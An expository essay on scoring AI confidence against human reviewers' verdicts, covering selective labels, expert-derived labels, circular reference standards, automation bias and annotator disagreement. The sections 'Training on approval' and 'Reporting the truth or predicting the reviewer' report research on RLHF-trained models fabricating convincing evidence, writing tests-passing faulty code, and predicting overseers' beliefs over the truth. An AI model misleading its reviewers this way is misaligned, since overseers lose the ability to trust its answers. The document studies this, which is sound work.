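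Reviewers' decisions can also determine which outcomes are observed, which Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues called the selective labels problem in 2017. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, illustrates it with a small-loans company he once advised. Loan officers approved or refused each application, and the company never learned whether the refused applicants would have repaid. So it could check the AI system's judgement where the system was stricter than the officers, but not where it was more generous.

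In a hypothetical example, the system would approve 60 of 100 applicants. The officers approved 45 of those 60, and 5 of the 45 defaulted. Nobody knows whether the other 15 would have repaid, so the repayment rate among the 60 could be anything from 67% to 92%. If the system's average confidence that they will repay is 90%, it could be almost perfectly calibrated or 23 points overconfident.

The width of that range depends on how many applicants people refused but the system would approve. D'Amour explains how Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow the range with data from a randomized trial in which people decide with or without AI assistance. Each arm of the trial provides some outcomes that are missing from the other.

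An exact answer requires stronger assumptions, and *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) uses two. The first is that, among cases with the same recorded information, the decision that reveals the outcome is unrelated to what the outcome would be. This fails if a judge or loan officer acts on information the algorithm doesn't have, such as how an applicant behaved in an interview. The second is that every kind of case has some chance of being selected.

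The second assumption fails where people are most certain. If every loan officer refuses a certain kind of applicant, no such applicant gets the chance to repay. A model trained on repayment records has to extrapolate to these applicants, and *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) notes that nobody can assess how accurate people or machines are on them.

Researchers sometimes use expert opinion when the true outcome is unknown. In neurology, a treatment decision can prevent anyone from learning whether a patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses standard metrics for patients whose outcome is certain and, for the rest, experts' guesses about the recovery they might have had. For the second group, a calibration score can only measure agreement with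 the experts.

### When experts know more than the record

Obermeyer concludes from the knee study that "algorithms should learn from nature, not humans". *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) makes a good case for learning from both, because a recorded outcome is often only a stand-in for what people care about and can carry its own bias. In one of its examples, taken from Obermeyer's earlier work, some health programmes used a patient's future costs as a measure of need, but Black patients often cost less than white patients with similar needs. A model could be perfectly calibrated to costs and still underestimate how much care Black patients needed.

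De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. The county's model predicts whether the authorities will place the child outside the home. Call workers judge more broadly whether the child is at risk, and many children at risk need help that doesn't involve separating the family.

The proposed method uses call workers' past decisions only where those decisions were consistent. Usually only one worker had assessed each call, so the researchers could not measure agreement directly. Instead, they trained a model to predict the workers' decisions and selected the calls it predicted with at least 95% confidence. They then estimated how each prediction would change if one worker's past decisions counted slightly more, and discarded calls where the prediction depended on only a few workers. They used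 the workers' decision as the training label for the remaining calls and the recorded outcome for all others.

On 46,544 calls from 2010 to 2014, a model trained on the combined labels was about as good at prioritizing eventual placements as one trained on placements alone, and considerably better at prioritizing calls where investigators later judged the allegations substantiated or the family was offered services. The workers evidently knew something about risk that placement records did not capture. But both of the extra measures reflect decisions by agency staff and exist only for calls that workers chose to investigate, so a blind spot common to the whole agency would not show up in them.

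The combined labels are an improvement if, on the calls where experts are consistent, their decisions match the real goal more often than the recorded outcomes do. This is plausible when experts have relevant knowledge and the outcome is narrower than the goal. It can also be true when no outcome exists because the experts were certain. But De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can verify it from records of decisions alone, because shared prejudice makes experts just as consistent as shared knowledge does.

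Researchers simulated this with emergency-room data and 20 artificial experts who decided which patients needed priority. The table gives each model's AUC, the probability that it ranks a patient who needs priority above one who doesn't. Random guessing scores 0.5.

| Experts' bias | Trained on outcomes alone | Trained on combined labels |
|---|---|---|
| Half of them turn away every woman | 0.795 | 0.816 |
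| All of them turn away 80% of women who need priority | 0.795 | 0.807 |
| All of them turn away every woman | 0.795 | 0.602 |

The method handles the first two biases because they leave the experts' decisions about women too unpredictable to pass the 95% threshold. In the last row, the decisions are perfectly predictable and don't depend on any one expert, so the method counts the prejudice as expertise. A model calibrated to these experts' agreement would assign almost full confidence to the judgment that women don't need priority, and a panel drawn from the same experts would confirm that judgment every time.

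De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest measuring how much the gap between groups' selection rates changes when experts' decisions are used in the labels, and treating a large change as a warning sign. In the simulation, the gap between women and men shifted by 59 points when all the experts turned away every woman, and by 10 to 21 points under the milder biases. In the hotline data, the share of top-priority calls involving at least one Black child rose only from 48.8% to 50.0%. This is mildly reassuring, but the gap may not change at all if the experts and the recorded outcomes share the same bias. A large change could also mean that the experts had corrected a bias in the outcomes rather than added one.

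## Labels that depend on the model being scored

The prejudiced experts in the emergency-room simulation would have made the same decisions without a model. In many evaluations, however, the model influences the verdicts used to score it, which makes the scoring circular. A reviewer may accept an answer because the model sounded sure of it. Researchers may use the model's output to decide what counts as correct, and developers may train a model on reviewers' approval until it learns what reviewers approve of. In these situations t and f change with the model, so a model can look calibrated because it has changed them.

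### Confidence that confirms itself

Suppose a reviewer sees each answer together with the model's confidence, and accepts 95% of right answers however sure the model sounds. Wrong answers are more persuasive when the model sounds sure, so the chance of accepting one rises with the stated confidence c:

f = 0.1 + 0.6c.

(These rates are invented.) If half the model's answers are right, the reviewer's rate of agreement is

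q = 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × (0.1 + 0.6c) = 0.525 + 0.3c.

At a stated confidence of 75%, this comes to 0.525 + 0.225 = 0.75, so the reviewer's marks match the confidence exactly. The measured calibration error is zero, but the model is right only half the time, so the true error is 25 percentage points.

Repeated recalibration to the reviewer's agreement moves the model's confidence to 75%, even if nobody aims for that figure. If the model starts by stating an honest 50%, the reviewer agrees 67.5% of the time and the model looks underconfident. When a developer raises its confidence to 67.5%, the reviewer agrees about 73% of the time. Another round brings agreement to 74%. A model that starts at 95% also comes down to 75%, because each round removes 70% of the remaining distance.

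A proper scoring rule doesn't prevent this either. The expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where p is the model's reported confidence and q is the probability that the reviewer marks the answer correct. Honest reporting minimizes this score only if the second term doesn't depend on p. Here it does, because reviewers agree more often with a more confident model, which makes their marks easier to predict.

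| Stated confidence | Reviewer agrees | Brier score against the marks | Brier score against the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67.5% | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 75% | 75% | 0.188 | 0.313 |
| 94% | 81% | 0.173 | 0.444 |

The model scores best against the marks by stating 94%, even though the marks show that this is 13 points too high.

The same answers may even have more than one calibrated confidence level. Suppose another reviewer accepts 20% of wrong answers when the model states less than 70% confidence, and 70% of them otherwise. If t is still 95% and half the answers are right, a model that always states 57.5% gets 57.5% agreement, and one that always states 82.5% gets 82.5%. Both would have a perfect calibration plot.

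Hiding the confidence from the reviewer breaks this loop, although the answer itself can still sway anyone who sees it.

### How far people follow a model

The example assumes that people accept more wrong answers when a model seems sure of them. Plenty of evidence shows that people follow wrong advice, a tendency known as automation bias, but few experiments vary the confidence that comes with the advice.

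*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically, and they could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's suggestions. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six suggestions. Those physicians scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning and the others scored 84.9%; after adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points. The effect on the three affected cases was probably larger, because the score also covers the three cases with sound advice. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT.

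Radiologists in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues were swayed even more. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, reports that 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. Very experienced readers gave the correct rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right, but 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The inexperienced readers' f could therefore have been as high as 80%, depending on how many of their mistakes matched the suggestion. The experiment may exaggerate what happens in practice, because the first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

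*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of radiography, found a much smaller effect. Wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6% among students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers, and the feedback as a whole did more good than harm.

Keeping only the verdicts that reviewers feel sure about may not remove the model's influence on the labels. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when a decision aid suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% of the time when it suggested a wrong one. They felt somewhat more confident with the aid, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance, and their confidence did not vary with whether the aid was right.

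The participants in these experiments made their own diagnoses with advice rather than marking a model's answers. But a clinician who adopts a wrong suggestion would presumably have marked it "agree", so the results are a reasonable guide to f in shown review.

A displayed score can also make people more careful. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, with errors in three of the six cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. Each rating was the average of ratings by three language models from different families. The physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the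 effect of the ratings from that of the benchmark figure, and it didn't test what happens when the ratings are too high.

### When inflated confidence helps

In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) found that people became more accurate when shown advice with inflated confidence. Participants answered two-choice questions, such as which city a photograph showed or whether a comment was sarcastic, by moving a pointer along a scale. They then saw the advice marked on the same scale and could move their pointer. The "AI" advice was actually the average answer of earlier participants. Before its confidence was inflated, it was roughly calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.074.

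In the first round, the advice was right about 80% of the time. Participants' accuracy with advice was between 74% and 77% on the four tasks, so most would have done better by copying the advice. They changed their response only about half the time. Vodrahalli and colleagues trained neural networks on these data to predict whether a person would respond to advice and how far they would move. They then searched for the adjustment to the displayed confidence that would give the best final answers. The adjustment made the advice look more certain but never changed which answer it favoured.

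New participants in the United States generally did better with the inflated advice. In a British sample, which answered only the art and city questions, final accuracy was 5.2 points higher with the inflated advice than with the original. The gain was 8.5 points on art and 1.7 on cities.

Overstating the advice's confidence helped because the advice was more accurate than the people receiving it and they were using it too little. The gains were largest on the tasks where the advice was most accurate. The same adjustment would probably do harm on a task where users were more accurate than the model. The behaviour model also predicted that people would be most likely to change their response when the advice was confidently wrong, which fits the assumption that f rises with c.

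Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their method can mislead users, and they don't recommend it for practical use. They didn't test experts, or whether people learn to discount an adviser that always sounds sure. Their result is a good reason to judge a decision aid by the decisions people make with it, but it doesn't make the displayed number a probability. Scoring that number by how often users agree with the model would give the model a better score for being persuasive.

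### Reference standards that include the model

Labels can also become circular after the reviewers have finished, when researchers decide what counts as the correct answer. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical tests, addressed this problem in its 2007 *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests*. Researchers normally describe a test by its sensitivity, the share of people with a condition whom it detects, and its specificity, the share of people without the condition whom it clears. If they compare a new test only with another fallible test, the FDA asks them to report "percent agreement" instead, because two tests can agree and both be wrong.

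Some researchers try to avoid this problem with *discrepant resolution*. They run both tests on everyone, and where the results differ, they use a third, better test to find out which was right. They then correct the older test's results and recalculate. The FDA calls this "a more complicated wrong solution" and illustrates it with an example of 220 people, 51 of whom have the condition.

| New test | Older test | People | With the condition | Without it |
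|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 | 1 |
| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 | 165 |

The two tests agree on 211 of 220 people, or 95.9%. The better test, run on the nine disagreements, gives the same result as the new test in eight. After the correction, the new test appears to agree with the standard on 219 people, or 99.5%, and its apparent sensitivity is 45 out of 46, or 98%.

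The new test's true sensitivity is 44 out of 51, or 86%. It missed seven people with the condition, and the older test missed six of those seven. Nobody re-examined those six because the tests agreed about them. The procedure can turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse, so the apparent agreement can only rise. The FDA points out that even a coin flip would raise it. With nine coin flips in place of the better test, agreement in this example would rise to 98% on average.

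The formula for agreement shows what has gone wrong. Discrepant resolution finds the right answers that the reviewer rejected and restores them, but leaves the accepted wrong answers in place. Even with a perfect third test, the model's apparent accuracy is therefore

m + (1 − m)f,

which is never lower than its true accuracy. The lenient reviewer from earlier, who accepts 95% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, agrees with a 90% accurate model 89.5% of the time. Those marks happen to be nearly correct. After perfect resolution of every disagreement, the model appears to be 94% accurate, so the extra work has made the estimate worse.

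To fix this, the FDA suggests applying the better test to all the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements, then adjusting the estimates for the sampling.

### Four studies with the model in the standard

*Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* (Langius-Wiffen, de Jong and colleagues, 2023) used discrepant resolution to test a commercial AI system that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. The researchers compared the AI's output on 3,316 scans with reports that radiologists had written without AI help. The two agreed on 3,221 scans, and the researchers counted these as correct. Two readers who could see the AI's output judged the other 95, and a third settled any disputes. By this standard, the AI's sensitivity was 96.8% and the radiologists' was 91.6%.

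If 1% of the 2,588 scans that both the AI and the radiologists had called negative contained a clot, the AI's sensitivity would have been about 93%. Langius-Wiffen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't re-examine these scans, but reply that shared mistakes wouldn't affect the comparison between the AI and the radiologists. They are right that shared misses wouldn't change which came out ahead, since each counts equally against both, but 96.8% could still be too high an estimate of the share of clots that the AI finds. The comparison is also weakened because the readers who settled the disagreements could see the AI's answer. Most of the clots that the radiologists had missed were in the smallest branches of the arteries, and experts often disagree about small clots.

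A study of eye screening in Thailand shows how much difference the agreed cases can make. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) compared an algorithm with local graders on 25,326 retinal images from people with diabetes. A panel of specialists judged the images the two disagreed on and a random 5% of those they agreed on. When the two agreed on whether a patient had at least moderate disease, the panel overruled them in 3.8% of the sampled cases. The researchers then estimated what they would have found if the panel had judged every image.

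| At least moderate disease | Sensitivity, agreements counted as correct | Sensitivity, adjusted | Specificity, agreements counted as correct | Specificity, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 96.8% | 86.2% | 95.6% | 93.4% |
| Local graders | 73.4% | 61.1% | 98.0% | 95.9% |

An error rate of 3.8% lowered the algorithm's sensitivity by more than 10 points because only about 12% of the images showed at least moderate disease. A few overlooked cases in every hundred images therefore added a lot to the total number of cases. The algorithm's lead over the graders hardly changed, which supports Langius-Wiffen and colleagues' argument about comparisons. The abstract gives only the unadjusted figures.

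*Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists* scored an AI on X-rays of dogs and cats using labels that depended partly on the AI's own readings. According to a commentary by Joslyn, Faulkner and colleagues (2025), the study called each finding normal or abnormal based on the median opinion of the AI and the radiologists who had read the X-ray. On average, fewer than six radiologists had read each one, so a single opinion could matter. If four radiologists and an AI all guessed at random, the AI would match the majority of the five about 69% of the time, compared with 50% against an independent standard. The FDA guidance warns against comparing a new test with a procedure that incorporates it.

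The study also sorted findings into easy and hard ones by the spread of opinion, again including the AI's, and reported that the AI did better than the median radiologist on both. Joslyn and colleagues argue that the sorting could have produced this result. They don't recalculate the results without the AI's vote, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

The AI's role was more indirect in a chest X-ray benchmark from January 2026. For *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease*, Wei, Flanders and colleagues (2026) used two language models to turn existing radiology reports into suggested labels. Three radiologists then looked at each of 1,000 X-rays and marked whether they agreed with the suggestions. At least two of the three agreed fully on 381 X-rays, and the final benchmark contains 200 of those.

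Most of the suggestions failed, so the radiologists evidently didn't approve them automatically. But Wei and colleagues are too confident when they argue that the AI's help should not compromise accuracy because three radiologists verify each X-ray. All three saw the same suggestion, so it could have misled them in the same way. The benchmark may also favor X-rays that are easier to read, because those whose reports confused the language models were less likely to be included. The circularity is still much weaker than in the veterinary study, because the suggestions came from text that a human radiologist had written, while the models being tested will have to read the image.

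### Training on approval

So far the model's answers have stayed the same while the verdicts changed, but many developers also use human verdicts to change the answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and a second model, called the reward model, is trained to predict those ratings. The developer then trains the first model to produce outputs that the reward model rates highly. Approval can rise because the answers have become more accurate or because the wrong ones have become more convincing.

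Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried to measure which of these happens. They trained one small language model to answer two-choice questions about long passages and another to write short programs. They used two reward models for the questions. The general one was trained on people's preferences between chatbot responses, and the specific one on people's judgements of arguments about such passages. They rewarded programs for passing the two simplest available tests, which imitates how people tended to check code. Human reviewers then judged 250 outputs from before training and 250 from after, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program.

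| Task and reward | Change in approval, in points | Wrong answers accepted (f), before and after | Reviewers' error rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Questions, specific reward | +6.0 | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Programs | +14.3 | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three experiments. Recalibrating these models on the reviewers' verdicts would have raised their average confidence by 6 to 14 points, with almost no improvement in correctness to justify it. With the specific reward, reviewers did worse than chance. The trained models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers, and wrote faulty programs that were harder to read but passed the tests reviewers thought of.

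The paper became a standard example of ordinary training going wrong, but a 2026 re-examination on the ICLR conference's blog casts doubt on that reading. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll report that the code cut off the passages, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, after a few hundred. In about 86% to 88% of the examples, the remaining text was not enough to determine the answer. The reward models received none of the passage text.

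In the agreement formula, q = f + (t − f)m, one extra point of accuracy adds t − f points of approval, and one extra point of f adds 1 − m. A judge who hasn't seen the passage can hardly tell right answers from wrong ones, so t and f are nearly equal. Greater accuracy then adds almost no approval, and the model can gain approval only by being more convincing. With the lenient reviewer and a model that is right half the time, an extra point of accuracy adds 0.55 points of approval and an extra point of f adds 0.5. If the model is right 90% of the time, an extra point of f adds only 0.1.

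Chandna and his co-authors repeated the experiment with the general reward, using a newer model and giving both models the whole passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed at about 50%. When they cut the passages again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore depended on more than the missing text. They did not rerun the experiment with the specific reward or the one with programs, where they found less severe truncation, and they did not repeat the human study.

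Wen and colleagues replied in the version of the re-examination on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They say that truncation is common in popular training software, and that they withheld the passage on purpose to imitate supervisors who have no time to check a long document. Some real oversight does work this way, but their paper had presented its method as standard practice and hadn't mentioned the truncation or the withheld passage.

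The human measurements still show that optimizing against a judge that can't check the facts can produce answers that fool people who can. Reviewers who had the passage in front of them accepted many more wrong answers after the model was trained. The experiments are poor evidence that ordinary RLHF does this, or of how large the effect would be. Chandna and his co-authors accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that misleading behavior has already appeared in deployed systems trained on feedback from users.

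### Reporting the truth or predicting the reviewer

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the underlying problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center. In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault and people watch through cameras. A thief could tamper with a camera so that the diamond still seems to be there. Suppose the developers train the AI to answer "Is the diamond safe?" and reward it for matching the judgement of people who have watched the video. The AI could learn to answer from its own information about the diamond, or to predict what a person watching the video would believe.

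Both strategies get a perfect score as long as the people are right. Their scores differ only when the video has fooled the people but not the AI. In those cases the labels mark the true answer as wrong, so predicting the people's answer scores higher. Likewise, an AI that reports what it knows will state a confidence close to m, and one that predicts the viewers will state q. A calibration test that uses the viewers' labels will score q higher, however much the AI knows about the diamond. More labels from the same viewers can't fix this. The developers need cases in which they know the answer independently, such as audits with verified outcomes.

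### When the reviewer speaks first

Reviewers can also influence the model. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested 21 configurations of eight language models on 61 published medical cases. Each model first listed possible diagnoses and next steps on its own. It then saw the case again with a clinician's reasoning and an instruction to do its own analysis.

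The models' answers became much more similar to the clinician's. The share of responses with at least three diagnoses in common with an expert's list rose from 65.8% to 93.5%, and for next steps it rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. All 21 configurations became more likely to include the correct diagnosis, by 20.4 percentage points on average, but the expert's list in this comparison always contained it, so some of the gain was probably copying. When the clinician's list left out the correct diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 points less often on average. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, while Gemini 3 Pro at its highest reasoning setting hardly changed.

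GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the misleading clinician's recommendations that expert raters had judged potentially fatal, while Gemini 3 Pro at its highest setting repeated 11.1%.

A clinician who treats the model's agreement as a second opinion can be misled if the model is repeating the clinician's answer. Suppose a clinician and a model are each right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question and make their mistakes independently. They will agree 68% of the time, and when they do, they will be right 94% of the time. If the model instead repeats the clinician's answer, they will always agree but will be right only 80% of the time. A clinician who still assumes the mistakes are independent will be 94% confident, which is 14 points too high.

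Lopez and colleagues found two ways to reduce the copying. Running the model 20 times and keeping only the next steps that appeared in more than half of the runs cut the average share of potentially fatal steps that models repeated from 32.1% to 5.3%. Telling the model that the clinician was unsure restored the accuracy lost to misleading input and kept the benefit of expert input in the three models they tried this on. A clinician who wants an independent opinion can also ask for the model's diagnosis before sharing their own.

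## Questions where human judgement is the standard

So far, reviewers have judged matters of fact they could be wrong about, such as a diagnosis, a loan or a diamond in a vault. But whether a comment is rude or a reply is kind depends on how people take it, not on a separate fact. It is hard to see how a comment could be rude if nobody who understood it would find it rude. If 60% of people find it rude, 60% may be the best confidence a model can give, and in that case a model that has learned to predict its reviewers is doing what it should.

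### The argument against majority labels

*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) argues against the common practice of treating the majority's label as correct and computing the expected calibration error (ECE) against it.

1. On some items, people who understand the task still choose different labels, and no single label is the right one.
2. A model that gives each label the share of people who would choose it should count as perfectly calibrated.
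3. This model's top answer is always the majority's answer, so its accuracy against the majority label is 100%.
4. Its confidence in that answer is the majority's vote share, which is below 100% whenever anyone dissents.
5. Its accuracy therefore exceeds its confidence, and the ECE is above zero.
6. So the ECE against the majority label penalises a model that should have had a perfect score.

Baan and colleagues demonstrated the problem on ChaosNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. For each pair, 100 people judged whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The researchers compared RoBERTa, a language model trained for this task, with an "oracle" whose predictions were the vote shares.

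| | RoBERTa | RoBERTa after temperature scaling | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the majority label | 74% | 74% | 100% |
| ECE against the majority label | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Average distance from the vote shares | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0 |

An oracle that knows how everybody voted has an ECE of 0.25, because the average majority contained 75% of the voters. Temperature scaling cut RoBERTa's ECE by almost four-fifths, so its ECE is now far better than the oracle's, but it cut the model's distance from the votes by only about 15%. The effect would be smaller on ordinary data, because ChaosNLI uses pairs on which at most three of five earlier annotators had agreed.

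The ECE is calculated correctly here. A stated 60% is too low as the probability that the majority chose this label, but exactly right as the probability that a randomly chosen annotator agrees with it. The argument is about which of these events to score, and it depends almost entirely on the second premise.

### Measuring the match to the votes

The oracle would be calibrated if confidence were scored against a randomly chosen annotator's answer, but errors on different items could still cancel out. Suppose 55% of people call one comment rude and 95% call another rude. A model that says 75% for both would have an ECE of zero, although it is 20 points off on each. Baan and colleagues therefore propose three measures that compare the model with the annotators' votes on each item separately.

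DistCE is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the vote shares, and it runs from 0 to 1. EntCE is the entropy of the model's probabilities minus the entropy of the votes, where entropy measures how evenly each is spread across the labels. A negative value means the model's probabilities are less evenly spread than the votes. RankCS is the share of items on which the model ranks the labels in the same order as the voters.

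The blurred photograph of a dog, with 60% of votes for cat, 30% for dog and 10% for toad, shows how they differ.

| Model's probabilities (cat, dog, toad) | DistCE | EntCE | Same order as the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 80%, 15%, 5% | 0.20 | −0.29 | Yes |
| 30%, 60%, 10% | 0.30 | 0 | No |

The last model's probabilities are exactly as spread out as the votes, so EntCE gives it a perfect score even though its top choice is a different animal. DistCE is the strictest of the three. Baan and colleagues call it a proper scoring rule, which is true only if the vote share is known. With a single vote per item, DistCE is one minus the probability the model gave the chosen label. On a question that splits people 60–40, the model would then score best by stating 100% for the majority's answer, a flaw the Brier score doesn't have.

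Even with 100 votes per item, it is unclear how closely a model's predictions can reasonably be expected to match the vote proportions. Baan and colleagues built two stand-ins for a near-ideal model by drawing 20 of the 100 votes on each item and using their proportions as predictions. The stand-ins had almost identical patterns of error. RoBERTa made much larger errors on many items, both before and after temperature scaling. Scaling reduced the number of very bad predictions, but also the number of nearly perfect ones.

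### What majority labels do to recalibration

Recalibrating a model on majority labels can make its confidence a worse match for annotators' agreement. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, using an artificial dataset of three groups of points. Annotators agreed completely about two groups and split 70–30 on the third, but every point in the third group had the same majority label, so the labels didn't show the split. Temperature scaling on these labels made the model more confident. Its expected calibration error (ECE) against the majority label fell from 3.25% to 1.11%, while its ECE against a randomly drawn annotator's label rose from 6.26% to 9.64%.

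(Tao and colleagues call the randomly drawn label the "true label". It is one reviewer's verdict and not an outcome.)

With real annotators, temperature scaling on majority labels reduced calibration error somewhat, but much less than it could have. The table gives the ECE against randomly drawn annotators after temperature scaling on different kinds of labels. CIFAR-10H is a set of small photographs with about 51 annotations each.

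| Labels used for recalibration | CIFAR-10H | ChaosNLI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.97% | 27.79% |
| Majority labels | 4.29% | 10.55% |
| Full vote shares | 1.51% | 3.22% |
| One random annotator's label per item | 1.45% | 2.82% |

Temperature scaling worked as well with one label per item as with the whole panel's votes. A single vote is weak evidence of how the panel would divide on that item, but temperature scaling fits only one number, and over thousands of items dissenting votes appear about as often as they do in the full panel's votes. A developer with a fixed budget can therefore ask one randomly assigned person about each of many items. Fitting confidence to individual reviewers' verdicts inflated it when reviewers were lenient about facts, but the procedure is correct here because the model is supposed to predict those verdicts.

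Averaging graded ratings loses information in a similar way. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) gives the example of five people who rate an item 1, 1, 0, 1 and 2 on a scale from 0 to 4. The distribution is 20% for 0, 60% for 1 and 20% for 2. The average is 1, but ratings of 0, 0, 0, 1 and 4 also average 1, even though one person gave the highest possible rating. Turning the ratings into "yes" or "no" discards even more information.

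*Reducing Supervision Uncertainty Induces Model Miscalibration*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), identifies this collapsing of ratings as a cause of miscalibration on subjective tasks. Models trained on the full distribution of ratings matched human judgements better than models trained on collapsed ratings, needed much less recalibration, and predicted at least about as well.

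### Vote shares and the probability of being right

Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, reject the premise that a model is calibrated if it matches the vote shares. They accuse Baan and colleagues of confusing the proportion of annotators who choose an answer with the probability that the answer is correct. In their example, which draws on a 2022 survey, about 10% of American adults would say that the Earth is flat and another 10% would be unsure. A model with access to the scientific evidence should not give a flat Earth a probability of 10% just because 10% of people believe in it.

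A vote share can also be too low as a confidence level. Suppose 101 judges are each right 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Their majority will be right about 98% of the time, so an answer with 60% of the votes may be nearly certain to be right. Wagner and Abend acknowledge that this "wisdom of the crowd" appears in some domains but not others.

They also object to the common practice of having a model pick its answer at random in proportion to vote shares. If a tenth of reviewers said the Earth is flat, the model would confidently say so in one conversation in ten, and no single user would learn that opinions differ. They would rather have the model describe the spread of opinion in a single answer. This advice also applies to matters of taste, because someone who asks whether a joke is offensive is better served by "about a third of people would think so" than by a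 verdict chosen at random.

The rest of the objection is decisive when a question has a factual answer. When it doesn't, "the probability that the answer is correct" can only refer to people's judgement, so there is no separate truth to confuse with the vote share. ChaosNLI doesn't clearly fit either case. Its annotators worked under strict guidelines and quality checks, which is good evidence that carelessness doesn't explain most of their disagreement. But careful people also disagree about facts, so this doesn't show that the questions lack factual answers.

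Baan and colleagues themselves answer much of the objection in their 2024 paper by separating uncertainty about human labels, meaning how people would vote, from uncertainty about the model's own errors. If a model gives "rude" and "not rude" 50% each, it may have learned that people are split, or it may have failed to interpret the slang in the comment. One set of probabilities can't express both kinds of uncertainty, so they recommend using the probabilities for the spread of human labels and training a separate component to predict when the model is likely to be wrong. A moderation system could then report that half of readers would find a comment rude and how reliable that estimate is.

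### Three evenly split votes

Three invented cases show where each view works. In each, ten reviewers split five to five.

Suppose ten radiologists split five to five on whether the lump in each of 100 scans is malignant, and biopsies later find 80 cancers. A model that gives a 50% chance of cancer for each scan matches the votes, so its DistCE is zero, but its forecasts are 30 points too low. Against the biopsies, its Brier score is 0.25, compared with 0.16 for a model that gives 80%. A single biopsy couldn't show this error, because events with a 50% chance happen half the time.

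Tao and colleagues take the opposite view of a similar case. They say in their introduction that disagreement among dermatologists over whether a skin lesion is malignant is uncertainty that no one can remove, so the model should reproduce it. Their experiments on skin images also used simulated dermatologists, whose error rates depended only on the type of lesion. Such experiments can show that a method reproduces the panel's disagreement, but not that a patient should want it to. The patient needs the probability of cancer. Doctors' disagreement is useful as evidence about that probability and as a warning that a second opinion may differ from the first.

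Suppose a message contains a word that was once only a slur, but that members of the group it targeted now use among themselves. Five reviewers from the group find the message harmless, and five from outside it find the message offensive. No test will show that either side has misjudged how offensive it is, so Wagner and Abend's objection has little force here. But 50% confidence that the message is offensive is still a poor answer. It matches neither group, since the share who found the message offensive was 0% in one and 100% in the other. It also depends on who was on the panel. With two members of the group and eight outsiders, the overall share would have been 80%.

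Baan and colleagues warned in 2024 that a pooled distribution may not represent the subgroups within it. A model should therefore predict each group's vote separately if the annotators' backgrounds are known. Somebody still has to decide whose judgement counts on the platform, whatever the calibration score. Some of the disagreement may also be factual. If the outsiders assumed that a stranger had sent the message as an attack, they might change their minds on learning that it came from a friend.

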